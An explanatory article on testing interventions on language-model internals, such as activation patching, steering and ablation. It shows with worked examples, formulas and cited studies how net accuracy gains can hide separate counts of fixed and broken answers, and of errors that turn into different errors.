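# Counting fixes and breaks when testing interventions on a language model's internals

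## What are patching, steering and ablation, and how are their effects usually reported?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, whose intermediate results are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out what those numbers do. One of its main methods is to change some of them while the model is running and see how this affects the answer.

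An intervention changes a model's internal computation during a single run, without changing its weights, the parameters set by training. The baseline is the same model run on the same input without the intervention. Researchers mostly use three interventions. Patching replaces an intermediate result with one recorded on another input, steering adds a chosen direction to an intermediate result, and ablation removes a component's contribution. Researchers usually report the effect as one average over a test set, such as a two-point rise in accuracy. An intervention may correct some answers and spoil others, and the average doesn't show how many of each.

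### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the design for readers outside the field. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum"). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each revise them. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, as is the output of a single component inside a layer. The successive vectors at one position, from the first layer to the last, make up the residual stream.

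Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads. Each head computes how much weight to give the current and earlier positions, then brings a weighted mix of information from them to the current one. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", only attention can carry information about "Eiffel" to the final "in", where the model predicts the next word. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately.

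Both blocks add their output to the residual stream and overwrite nothing. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write a layer that receives the vector x as:

middle = x + attention(x)

output = middle + MLP(middle)

Each component's output goes into one running sum, so it can affect any later component, as Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* Changing one head therefore changes the input to everything downstream of it. The models in their study have many places to intervene, with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks each, and hundreds of thousands of neurons inside the MLPs.

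After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that a logit has no absolute scale, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A logit is therefore informative only when compared with another logit.

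### Patching

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate patching with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores its activations.
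2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation (say, the output of one MLP at the last token of the landmark's name) with the stored value from the clean run. The remaining layers compute as normal.

If the patched run outputs "Paris", the activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer. Researchers typically repeat the third step for every layer or head and plot the results.

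"Clean" and "corrupted" describe the roles of the prompts, not whether their answers are correct. A patch can therefore restore clean-run behaviour while making the answer wrong. The Colosseum prompt is grammatical and has a true answer, but the patch succeeds when the model completes it with a false one. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of number comparison, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues patched activations from a prompt asking for the larger of 60 and 10 into one asking for the larger of 3 and 10. A successful patch made the model answer 3 instead of 10.

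Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens, so they don't have to find a matching second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping words in the prompt, testing factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. The peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise. They recommend swapping words because noise may put the model into states that never occur with ordinary text.

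Patching also works in reverse. The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt, overwrites one activation with its value from the Colosseum run, and checks whether the model still answers "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and call patching that restores the behaviour denoising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour and noising tests whether it is necessary for it, but neither result implies the other.

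A patch in either direction can only reveal components that handle the difference between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching into "The Colosseum is in" from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead finds those that handle the language, and may not affect how the model recalls the fact.

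### Steering

Steering adds the same vector to whatever the model has computed, so it needs no second prompt at the time of the run. It does need some preparation. The common recipe, as *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) sets it out, starts from pairs of texts that share a prompt and differ in the response: one response shows the behaviour of interest and the other does not. The researcher runs both through the model, records the residual stream at a chosen layer, and averages the differences:

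v = mean of (activation with the behaviour − activation without it)

This vector v is the difference-of-means direction. During the test run, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α is the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative α pushes it away, and an α of zero gives the baseline run.

Suppose the behaviour is answering in French. Each pair would contain the same question with a French reply and with an English reply. While the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", the researcher adds the direction v, multiplied by α, to the residual stream at, say, layer 15, and the later layers compute from the shifted vector. If the direction works, French words get higher scores. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes a variant that uses the difference between the average activations on two separate sets of prompts instead of matched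 pairs, and notes that researchers usually pick the layer by trying several on a validation set.

Adding the same steering vector at the same strength can change the output too little on one prompt and too much on another. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the effect depends on the activation the vector is added to and on what the rest of the network does with the sum.

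### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution to test how the model behaves without it. For example, a researcher might suspect that an attention head moves information about the landmark's location to the end of the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". To test this, the researcher overwrites that head's output and checks whether the model still produces "Paris".

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt, which makes it the same operation as noising. Researchers tend to call this operation patching when they chose the other prompt to isolate one difference, and ablation when they only want to remove the original information.

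Setting a head's output to zero can ruin an answer even if the head carried nothing about the Eiffel Tower. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output into an average part, which is present for every prompt, and a deviation specific to the input. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation also removes the average, a constant that later layers were trained with. The study still used zero ablation, because the versions of mean ablation it tried often showed little difference between groups of heads. It interprets its results only as evidence of what happens when a group of heads is completely off. Li and Subramani also set components to zero, then repeated their experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions.

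An answer that survives ablation is weaker evidence than it looks, since other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

### The usual measures

All three interventions fit one scheme, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues express as a subtraction. Researchers compute a score of the model's output with and without the intervention and report the difference, but they use different scores.

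The simplest is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of examples:

change in accuracy = accuracy with the intervention − accuracy in the baseline run

Li and Subramani, for example, take the highest-scoring token as the model's answer and compute accuracy on 200 examples per task. When a behaviour has no right answer, researchers report how often it occurs instead. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports that adding a direction inside a Llama model raised the rate of one style of response from 0% to 86%, while adding a random direction of the same length changed nothing.

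Accuracy is coarse. A patch that brings "Paris" from far behind "Rome" to just behind it does not register at all, and a small further nudge then counts as a full success. Researchers who want to see partial effects use the logit difference:

logit difference = logit of the correct answer − logit of a chosen wrong answer

For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the logit difference is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", so it is positive when "Paris" is ahead. Researchers usually report its mean over all prompts, or the change in that mean. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most for exploratory work because components add to the residual stream, so their effects on logits roughly add up too. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. They also warn that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately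 can lower the logit of the wrong answer and so raise the difference, even though the model has not improved at the task. They consider accuracy a good measure for a final check on a hypothesis, since whether the model gets the question right is in some sense what matters.

Logit differences vary in size from prompt to prompt and from model to model. To put patching results on a common scale, researchers divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

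recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the same score, usually the logit difference, measured in one of the three runs. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean score in full. Zhang and Nanda say that the value typically lies between the two. Nothing in the formula forces it to. Take an invented case in which the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and no other word is in contention:

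| Logit difference in the patched run | Recovery | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| −4.4 | −0.2 | Rome |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | Rome |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Paris |
| 5.4 | 1.2 | Paris |

Recovery falls below 0 when the patch pushes the output further from clean behaviour than the corruption did, and it exceeds 1 when the patch pushes the output past clean behaviour. In this example, the model's answer flips at a recovery between 0.4 and 0.5. With other starting values it would flip elsewhere, so a reader can't tell from recovery alone which answer the model gave.

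When the clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, and a tiny fluctuation produces an enormous percentage. For this reason, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports plain logit differences for its scrambled control inputs. The result also depends on whether scores are averaged across prompts before or after dividing. For example, if one prompt has clean, corrupted and patched scores of 4, −4 and 0, and another has scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, their recoveries are 0.5 and 3, which average to 1.75. Averaging the scores before dividing gives about 0.53.

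*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models state their certainty, reports a rarer measure that comes closer to tracking individual answers: the share of trials in which the top-scoring token differs from the one in the clean run. This measure does not separate improvements from harmful changes.

### Explaining and correcting

Researchers use these tools to learn how a model works or to make it behave better, for instance by correcting its mistakes, and a result that serves one purpose may be useless for the other. Researchers trying to explain a behaviour can learn as much from destroying a right answer as from restoring one, and may well choose prompts on which the behaviour is easy to see. An intervention meant to correct mistakes has to run on whatever inputs the model receives, including those it already handled well, so each right answer it destroys counts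 against it.

Finding where a model makes an error does not guarantee that intervening there will correct it. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, tested this on sign errors in mathematics, where a model writes a minus for a plus (or the reverse) but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In all five models they tested in full, the wrong sign emerged mostly in the last quarter of the network. Subtracting a single direction flipped 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in one set of calculus problems on Llama-3.3-70B. The same procedure flipped almost none in Microsoft's Phi-4, although the location of the error was just as clear.

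Edits to stored facts show a similar gap. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the layers that patching identified as important for recalling a fact with the layers where an edit worked best. The two matched closely in one model, LLaDA (correlation 0.98), but only loosely in another, Dream (0.33). Patching can show where a computation happens, but researchers need a separate test to learn whether intervening there repairs anything.

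A researcher can test an intervention unusually directly, by running the same model on the same input with and without it. A doctor cannot do the same with a drug and a placebo, because a patient cannot receive both separately at the same moment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) formally states that the input and the intervention together determine a network's activations and output scores. Randomness enters when tokens are sampled from the output probabilities, and a researcher can remove it by always taking the top-scoring token.

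Long answers need more care because changing one word can change everything the model writes after it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore replayed each of the model's own solutions token by token and intervened only at the sign in question. In any setup, each example has two outcomes, one with the intervention and one without. The researcher can then count how many wrong answers the intervention fixed and how many right ones it broke.

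## What can a net gain hide?

When a researcher runs each example with and without the intervention, there are four possible results:

| | Right with the intervention | Wrong with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the baseline run | stays right | break |
| Wrong in the baseline run | fix | stays wrong |

A fix is an example that the model answered wrongly in the baseline run and correctly under the intervention. A break is the reverse. Only fixes and breaks change accuracy, so the net effect is fixes minus breaks, as a count or as a share of all examples. The "stays wrong" cell includes examples where the intervention changed one wrong answer to another.

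To fill in the table, a researcher needs the same examples in both runs and the same rule for what counts as correct. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) sets out these conditions for a related case, in which a further model call revises or replaces an answer. Much of the evidence in this section comes from similar studies, in which researchers asked a model to reconsider, reworded its prompt or retrained it. They did not intervene directly on its activations, but the method of counting fixes and breaks is the same.

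### Two ways to gain two points

Suppose that a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. A mild intervention fixes 20 answers and breaks none, while a disruptive one fixes 120 and breaks 100. Both raise accuracy by two points:

| Intervention | Stays right | Breaks | Fixes | Stays wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 800 | 0 | 20 | 180 | 82% |
| Disruptive | 700 | 100 | 120 | 80 | 82% |

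The disruptive intervention flipped 220 answers between right and wrong, and the mild one flipped 20. This difference matters to anyone who relied on the 100 answers that the disruptive intervention made wrong, and to a researcher who wants to know what an intervention does inside the model. Someone who knows only that accuracy rose from 80% to 82% can't tell which intervention was used. They can infer only that there were between 20 and 200 fixes, and 20 fewer breaks than fixes.

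Reitich applied the same reasoning to a published result on GPT-4. When asked to review its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems, the model went from 191 right to 183. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the published scores fit anything from no fixes and 8 breaks to 9 fixes and 17 breaks. In another version of the experiment, the researchers let the model revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, and the score rose to 195. No breaks were possible there, so the gain came from exactly four fixes.

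A net effect of zero is especially hard to interpret, because an intervention that does nothing also produces it. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open models to reconsider their answers. One of them, OLMo-3-7B, had 533 correct answers both before and after, with no fixes and no breaks, because the procedure kept its original answer in nearly every case. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of test questions. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on one set of exam questions changed by 0.0 points, but its accuracy on individual questions did change. The researchers sampled each question 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without, and found that accuracy on a question moved up or down by an average of 4.3 points, after subtracting an estimate of sampling noise. On the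 worst-affected tenth of the questions, accuracy fell by 19.7 points.

### How the change in accuracy depends on the baseline

Raw counts are hard to compare between test sets of different sizes and difficulty, so researchers turn them into rates. The fix rate F is the number of fixes divided by the number of baseline errors. The break rate B is the number of breaks divided by the number of baseline correct answers. (If the model made no errors in the baseline run, there is no fix rate, and if it got nothing right there is no break rate.)

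Let a be the baseline accuracy and N the number of examples. The model got aN examples right, and the intervention breaks a share B of them, which is aBN breaks. It got (1 − a)N wrong, and the intervention fixes a share F of those, which is (1 − a)FN fixes. Subtracting breaks from fixes and dividing by N gives:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)F − aB

For the disruptive intervention, F is 120/200, or 60%, and B is 100/800, or 12.5%. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, the two-point gain. The equation requires no statistical assumptions and holds exactly for any set of examples on which the researcher has counted all four cells. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for models that revise their own answers, using the share of right answers kept instead of the share broken.

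The intervention breaks even when (1 − a)F equals aB, which means:

F/B = a/(1 − a)

| Baseline accuracy | F/B needed to break even | Break rate that cancels even a 100% fix rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11.1% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5.3% |

A more accurate model has more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. The disruptive intervention's F/B of 4.8 is just enough for a net gain at a baseline accuracy of 80%. With the same fix and break rates, it would raise accuracy by almost 24 points at a baseline of 50% and lower it by more than 5 points at 90%.

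Two of Zhang's results show the effect in real data. Llama-3.1-8B, revising its answers to school mathematics problems, and Llama-3.1-70B, revising its answers to yes/no reading questions, each fixed 35.0% of their errors. The smaller model broke 19.1% of its right answers and the larger one only 5.4%, so by these rates the larger model revised better. But the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points and the larger one's fell by 1.1, because they started from different accuracies. The smaller model started at 17%, with 1,089 errors to fix and only 230 right answers to break. The larger one started at 89%, where it needed an F/B of about 8.4 to break even, and its F/B was 6.4.

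An intervention's F and B depend on the model and the test problems. Reitich gave each of two small models the other's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. When Llama 3.2 received Mistral's solutions, the fix rate was 40% and the break rate 27%, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral received Llama's, the rates were 80% and 6%, and accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Rates also differed between easier and harder problems within the same set, so an average rate from one mix of problems can be wrong for another.

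Fix rates and break rates tend to rise together. Yang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B-Instruct to revise its answers under three different prompts and averaged the results over three test sets. A prompt that encouraged confidence in the original answer gave a fix rate of 14.6% and a break rate of 3.8%. Repeating the question gave a fix rate of 29.3% and a break rate of 9.1%. A prompt that told the model to look for errors gave a fix rate of 48.7% and a break rate of 32.2%. A high fix rate on its own may mean only that the model changes its answers readily.

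A researcher who tests an intervention only on baseline errors can't see what it breaks, because there are no correct answers to lose. Baseline accuracy a is 0, so the change in accuracy equals the fix rate F. To measure breaks alone, a researcher can test only cases the baseline got right. Reitich took 357 programs that already passed their tests and had a model revise them, which broke 28. When the model also received supporting material written by another model, it broke 100.

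### A worked case from image questions

*HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) reports fix and break rates next to accuracy, and uses the same decomposition to explain why. The researchers tested models that answer questions about images. One test set has 340 captions such as "the cone is to the left of the car", and the model must say whether each is true. In the generic intervention, they told the model to think step by step on every example. In the matched intervention, they first tested how the model reacted to changes such as a blurred or blank image, and then chose one of three remedies: sharpen the image, tell the model not to guess from common sense, or have it check the spatial relation. These interventions change the prompt, and sometimes the image, but don't edit the activations directly.

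With no intervention, the model Qwen3-VL scored 87.4%. Generic prompting cut this to 76.2% and broke 15.5% of the correct answers. Matched prompts kept accuracy at 87.6% and broke 2.7%. These figures are enough to work out the fix rates, by rearranging the decomposition:

F = (change in accuracy + aB) / (1 − a)

For generic prompting this gives (−0.112 + 0.874 × 0.155) / 0.126, or 18.6%. For matched prompting it gives 20.3%, and the rate in the paper is 20.9%. The gap comes from rounding, which the division by a small number magnifies. The percentages correspond to these counts:

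| Prompting | Fixes, of 43 errors | Breaks, of 297 right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 8 (18.6%) | 46 (15.5%) | 76.2% |
| Matched | 9 (20.9%) | 8 (2.7%) | 87.6% |

The two methods fixed almost the same number of errors. Matched prompting came out 11 points ahead because it broke 38 fewer answers. At this baseline, lowering the break rate by one point raises accuracy by 0.87 points, compared with 0.13 points for a one-point increase in the fix rate.

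Qwen3-VL on the captions was the most favourable case for matched prompting, which still finished only one answer ahead of no intervention. Over all four models and four test sets, matched prompting scored 75.9%, against 75.7% for generic prompting and 76.6% for no intervention.

The same data include a real case like the invented 1,000-question example. On the 340 captions, generic prompting raised accuracy by 0.6 points in both Gemma 4 and LLaVA-Vicuna. The rates imply 22 fixes and 20 breaks in Gemma 4, but 2 fixes and no breaks in LLaVA-Vicuna.

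An overall score can also hide damage in speech transcription. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) compared language models that corrected draft transcripts with and without access to the audio. One model without the audio changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". When models revised their own drafts without the audio, they introduced errors into between 12.8% and 31.9% of the error-free drafts, depending on the collection of recordings. With the audio, they did so in 1.0% to 2.6%. The overall word error rate did not show this difference.

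### Rates with different denominators

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) counted the breaks caused by updating an image classifier. They call an image a negative flip if the old model labelled it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. They were concerned that photo software could, after an update, make mistakes on a user's old photos that it used to get right. Two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, both had an accuracy of 78.3% but differed on 10.4% of the test images. When they trained a smaller network twice, the error rate was 30.24% the first time and 30.29% the second, yet 6.44% of the images were negative flips.

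Their negative flip rate has a different denominator from the break rate:

negative flip rate = breaks / all examples = aB

The first of the smaller networks was right on 69.76% of the images, so a negative flip rate of 6.44% is a break rate of 6.44/69.76, or 9.2%. The near-equal error rates imply that fixes made up 6.39% of all images, which is a fix rate of 6.39/30.24, or 21.1%. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) extends the measure to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, and keeps Yan and colleagues' denominator.

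Breaks can legitimately be divided by all examples, which shows how much of the test set got worse, or by baseline correct answers, which shows how likely the intervention is to break a correct answer. Readers can draw wrong conclusions if they confuse the two rates or subtract rates with different denominators. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use software tools, calls unclear denominators the largest source of misreading in its field.

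In *HalluPrism*'s pooled results across all models and test sets, generic prompting fixed 9.7% of wrong answers and broke 4.1% of right ones. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points because only 23.4% of answers were wrong to begin with, while 76.6% were right (0.234 × 0.097 − 0.766 × 0.041 ≈ −0.009). Subtracting the break rate from the fix rate would instead suggest a gain of 5.6 points. That difference is guaranteed to have the same sign as the net effect only when baseline accuracy is exactly 50%, in which case it is twice the net effect.

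Subtracting the break rate from the fix rate gives the net effect when both rates have the same denominator. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a model's predictions at neighbouring layers and meets this condition by dividing both fixes and breaks by the total number of tokens in the group.

### When the net figure is enough

The net effect measures how much accuracy rose or fell, which is enough for some decisions. Suppose a developer must choose between two versions of a system for people who have never used either, and every wrong answer does the same harm, whether or not the other version would also have got the question wrong. The developer should pick the version with fewer errors, and counting fixes and breaks separately would not change that choice.

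This argument doesn't apply to research on mechanisms. The mild and disruptive interventions have the same net effect, but to explain what they do, a researcher would have to account for 20 changed outcomes with the mild one and 220 with the disruptive one.

A net gain can also hide an overall loss when breaks do more harm than fixes do good. People may have built other software that relies on the old answers, or stopped checking a kind of question that the model used to get right. Statisticians have debated the same issue in medicine. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes two treatments with the same average effect on survival. The first kills nobody who would have recovered untreated, while 10% of all patients would recover untreated but die under the second. Most people would call the second more harmful, even though survival rates don't distinguish the two. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric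 Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) notes that a physician may count a death caused by a drug as worse than a death the drug could have prevented.

### Weighing fixes against breaks

If one break costs as much as w fixes are worth, the researcher can put that price into the sum:

weighted net effect = fixes − w × breaks

Divided by the number of examples, this is (1 − a)F − w·aB, and the break-even condition becomes F/B = w·a/(1 − a). With w = 1 it is the ordinary net effect. *Russian roulette* (2024), a paper on medical decisions, uses a simple version in which a life saved counts +0.5 and a life lost to the treatment counts −1, so w is 2. Applied to the 1,000-question example, different prices give:

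| Price of a break (w) | Mild: 20 fixes, 0 breaks | Disruptive: 120 fixes, 100 breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | +20 |
| 1.2 | +20 | 0 |
| 2 | +20 | −80 |
| 5 | +20 | −380 |

A break can also have a weight below 1, meaning that it counts for less than a fix. Suppose a model screens requests, and a fix means blocking a dangerous request that it used to let through, while a break means blocking a harmless one. A developer might accept several breaks for each fix. Using a single weight assumes that all breaks are equally bad. If some are much worse than others, each kind needs its own weight.

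In medicine this sum is hard to compute, because no patient can be observed both with and without treatment. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a different paper from the 2022 one, works through an invented trial of antibiotics in which every patient is either helped or harmed. The data show only that the treatment harms between a third and a half of them. At w = 1 the treatment is at least as good as none, and above w = 2 it is worse. For values of w in between, the data aren't enough to determine which is better. A researcher who has run a language model on each example with and without the intervention has the actual counts and doesn't need such bounds.

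The counts of fixes and breaks don't determine w, the weight of a break relative to a fix. Zhang gives a similar formula with an extra term for the computation a revision requires, but evaluates it only with fixes and breaks weighted equally and the computation term set to zero. A researcher who doesn't know w can still calculate the largest w at which an intervention is worth using, which is the number of fixes divided by the number of breaks. This ratio is 1.2 for the disruptive intervention. For Llama-3.1-8B's revisions, with 381 fixes and 44 breaks, it is about 8.7, so they would remain worthwhile even if losing a right answer were eight times as bad as gaining one is good. For generic prompting of Qwen3-VL on the captions, it is 0.17.

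## Where do changed answers land, and which correct answers were at risk?

A count of fixes and breaks leaves out two things. When there are more than two possible answers, an intervention may move the model from one wrong answer to another, which is neither a fix nor a break. And when an intervention acts only on selected examples, most of the correct answers are never at risk, so the break rate over all correct answers can be low even if the intervention breaks half of the ones it acts on.

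Jiayi Li and Ruizhe Li measured both in *When Does Correction Become Repair?* Their procedure, called SAKIKO, tests steering on models that can use software tools. Before doing anything else, such a model has to choose one of four actions: call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly, or decline because no available tool can do the job. Suppose that a model would call a flight-search tool for each of three requests, and that steering makes it ask for more information instead:

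| Request | Right action | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| A flight search with no departure city | Ask for the city | Fix |
| The status of a flight, which the tool can't look up | Decline | Still wrong, in a different way |
| A flight search with every detail given | Call the tool | Break |

The model's behaviour changes in the same way all three times, but the number of right answers changes by +1, 0 and −1.

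### The test questions

SAKIKO's main test set comes from *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025). It starts from requests with a known correct tool call. A language model rewrote these to leave out a required detail, so that the right action is to ask for it, and wrote related requests that the tool can't handle, so that the right action is to decline. All the requests need live information, a database or some other tool, so a direct answer is made up and always counts as wrong. The model under test is given four written responses, one for each action, and its choice is the one it scores as most probable.

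Earlier benchmarks checked only whether a model called a tool when it shouldn't, not what it did instead. Qwen 2.5 7B avoided a tool call on 842 of the 1,295 requests it should have declined. Of those 842, it declined only 78, asked for further details on 645, and made up an answer on 119.

Ross and colleagues checked 50 of the requests labeled as ones a model should decline and found flaws in nine. A model could partly answer three of those nine without a tool.

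### Steering only where a detector fires

SAKIKO treats each combination of right action and wrong action as a separate kind of error, for example calling a tool when the model should have declined. Each common kind gets its own detector and its own steering direction. At test time, the procedure has three steps:

1. The model processes the request as usual, and the detector reads the activation at the last token of the prompt in one layer.
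2. The detector estimates how likely it is that the model is making this kind of error. If the estimate is below a threshold, the original choice stands.
3. Otherwise the model processes the request again, this time with the steering direction added to the MLP output of an earlier layer, at every token position.

The second run is necessary because steering acts on an earlier layer than the one the detector reads. In Qwen3-8B, steering acts on layer 21 and the detector reads layer 26.

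The detector is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers using learned weights. It is trained to separate examples of one kind of error from all the training examples that the model got right. For their later experiments, Li and Li tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8 and chose the lowest at which at least half of the flagged examples were the intended error. They checked this only on examples where the model had chosen the action involved in that error, such as a tool call. Up to half of the flagged examples could therefore be something else, including right answers.

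The early experiments computed the steering direction from differences between average activations, or with a related statistical method. The later ones used gradients, which show how a small change in the activation would raise the score of the right action relative to the wrong one.

### Five outcomes

In the early experiments, the researchers steered Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, for three kinds of error. On the 548 test questions, the detectors fired on 293: 200 errors and 93 right answers. These fall into five classes:

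| Before steering | After steering | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Same wrong action | 47 |
| Wrong | Right action (fix) | 107 |
| Wrong | Different wrong action | 46 |
| Right | Still right | 41 |
| Right | Wrong (break) | 52 |

The net effect is 107 − 52 = +55, a gain of ten percentage points in accuracy. The 46 errors that became differently wrong don't enter this sum at all. To take them into account, the researchers calculate what share of the errors that changed reached the right action:

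target-hit rate = fixes / (fixes + differently wrong)

For Phi-3.5-mini, the target-hit rate is 107/153, or 69.9%. If the model had picked at random among the three other actions, the rate would have been about a third, so steering did favour the right one. With only two possible actions, the target-hit rate is always 100%, because the only alternative to the wrong action is the right one.

The usual break rate, over all right answers, is 52/264, or 19.7%. The researchers also calculate a rate over only the right answers that the intervention touched:

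break rate over touched right answers = breaks / touched baseline correct answers = 52/93 = 55.9%

The overall rate is the touched rate multiplied by the share of right answers that the intervention touched (0.559 × 93/264 = 0.197). It can therefore be low because steering does little harm, or because the detector rarely fires on right answers. Developers need the overall rate to know how many right answers the whole system would lose. Only the touched rate shows how often steering breaks the right answers it touches, which here was more than half the time.

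The exact counts vary between runs. Across five runs with different random seeds, three of which also used newly chosen thresholds and strengths, the net effect ranged from +53 to +67 and the number of breaks from 16 to 52. In a repeat of the original run with the same code, seed and settings, the intervention fired on 243 decisions instead of 293 and broke 44 right answers instead of 52. The surviving records don't show why the repeat differed.

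### Why a higher threshold did not protect right answers

The detector was about as confident on right answers that broke as on those that survived (Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no difference, was −0.094, with p = 0.44). Steering only when the detector is more confident would therefore not single out the right answers that would survive. Even at a threshold of 0.9, more than half of the right answers that were steered still broke.

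A higher threshold means that fewer right answers are steered, which lowers the overall break rate. But it also leaves more errors unsteered, and any right answer that still triggers the detector is about as likely to break as before. Li and Li attribute this to an overlap inside the model between complete requests and requests with a detail missing. The detector's training is probably part of the reason too, because it taught the detector to tell errors from right answers, not to predict which right answers steering would break.

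The detector can still limit how many right answers are at risk. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers also ignored the detector and steered every example on which the model had called a tool. This put 176 right answers at risk and broke 29 of them. With the detector, steering reached only six right answers and broke none. In a separate run on Phi-3.5-mini, removing the detector changed the net effect from +62 to −32.

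On Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the net effect was higher without the detector (+94) than with it (+79). The reported ratios of fixes to breaks imply 116 fixes and 22 breaks without the detector, and 92 fixes and 13 breaks with it. The better choice depends on whether the 24 extra fixes without the detector are worth the nine extra breaks.

Reading a model's internal state accurately doesn't guarantee better steering. *VERS* (2026) used a detector to decide where to skip steering in a reasoning model. The detector was good at predicting when the model's next self-check would correct an error, but using it this way didn't improve the trade-off between accuracy and length.

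### Similar net effects, different destinations

On Qwen3-8B, the researchers compared steering with a much simpler intervention that leaves the activations alone and shifts the model's output scores by a fixed amount. Both targeted tool calls that the model should have declined to make, of which there were 87:

| | Steering | Output-score shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, of the 87 errors | 38 | 37 |
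| Differently wrong, of the 87 errors | 14 | 21 |
| Target-hit rate | 73.1% | 63.8% |
| Fixes on the whole test set | 40 | 41 |
| Breaks on the whole test set | 0 | 2 |
| Net effect | +40 | +39 |

The net effects of steering and the output-score shift differ by one answer, but the output-score shift changed seven more errors to another wrong action. The seven-error difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.189), and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, so it doesn't show that steering is generally less likely to replace one wrong action with another. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the output-score shift fixed more of the targeted errors than steering did (44 against 37) but broke more correct answers (6 against 1).

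Errors may move to other answers because a steering direction doesn't favour the same answer on every example. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in a Gemma model, a fixed direction built to favour right answers favoured whichever of the right and wrong answers already had the higher probability. If the same happens with four actions, pushing a model away from its preferred action may make it choose the next most probable one.

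The share of changed wrong answers that become right is easy to report, and at least one other study does so. *GeoPID* (2026) tested an intervention on models that process both images and text. On questions with at least three options, 678 wrong answers changed, and 74.0% of them became right. Switching to another option at random would have been right at most half the time.

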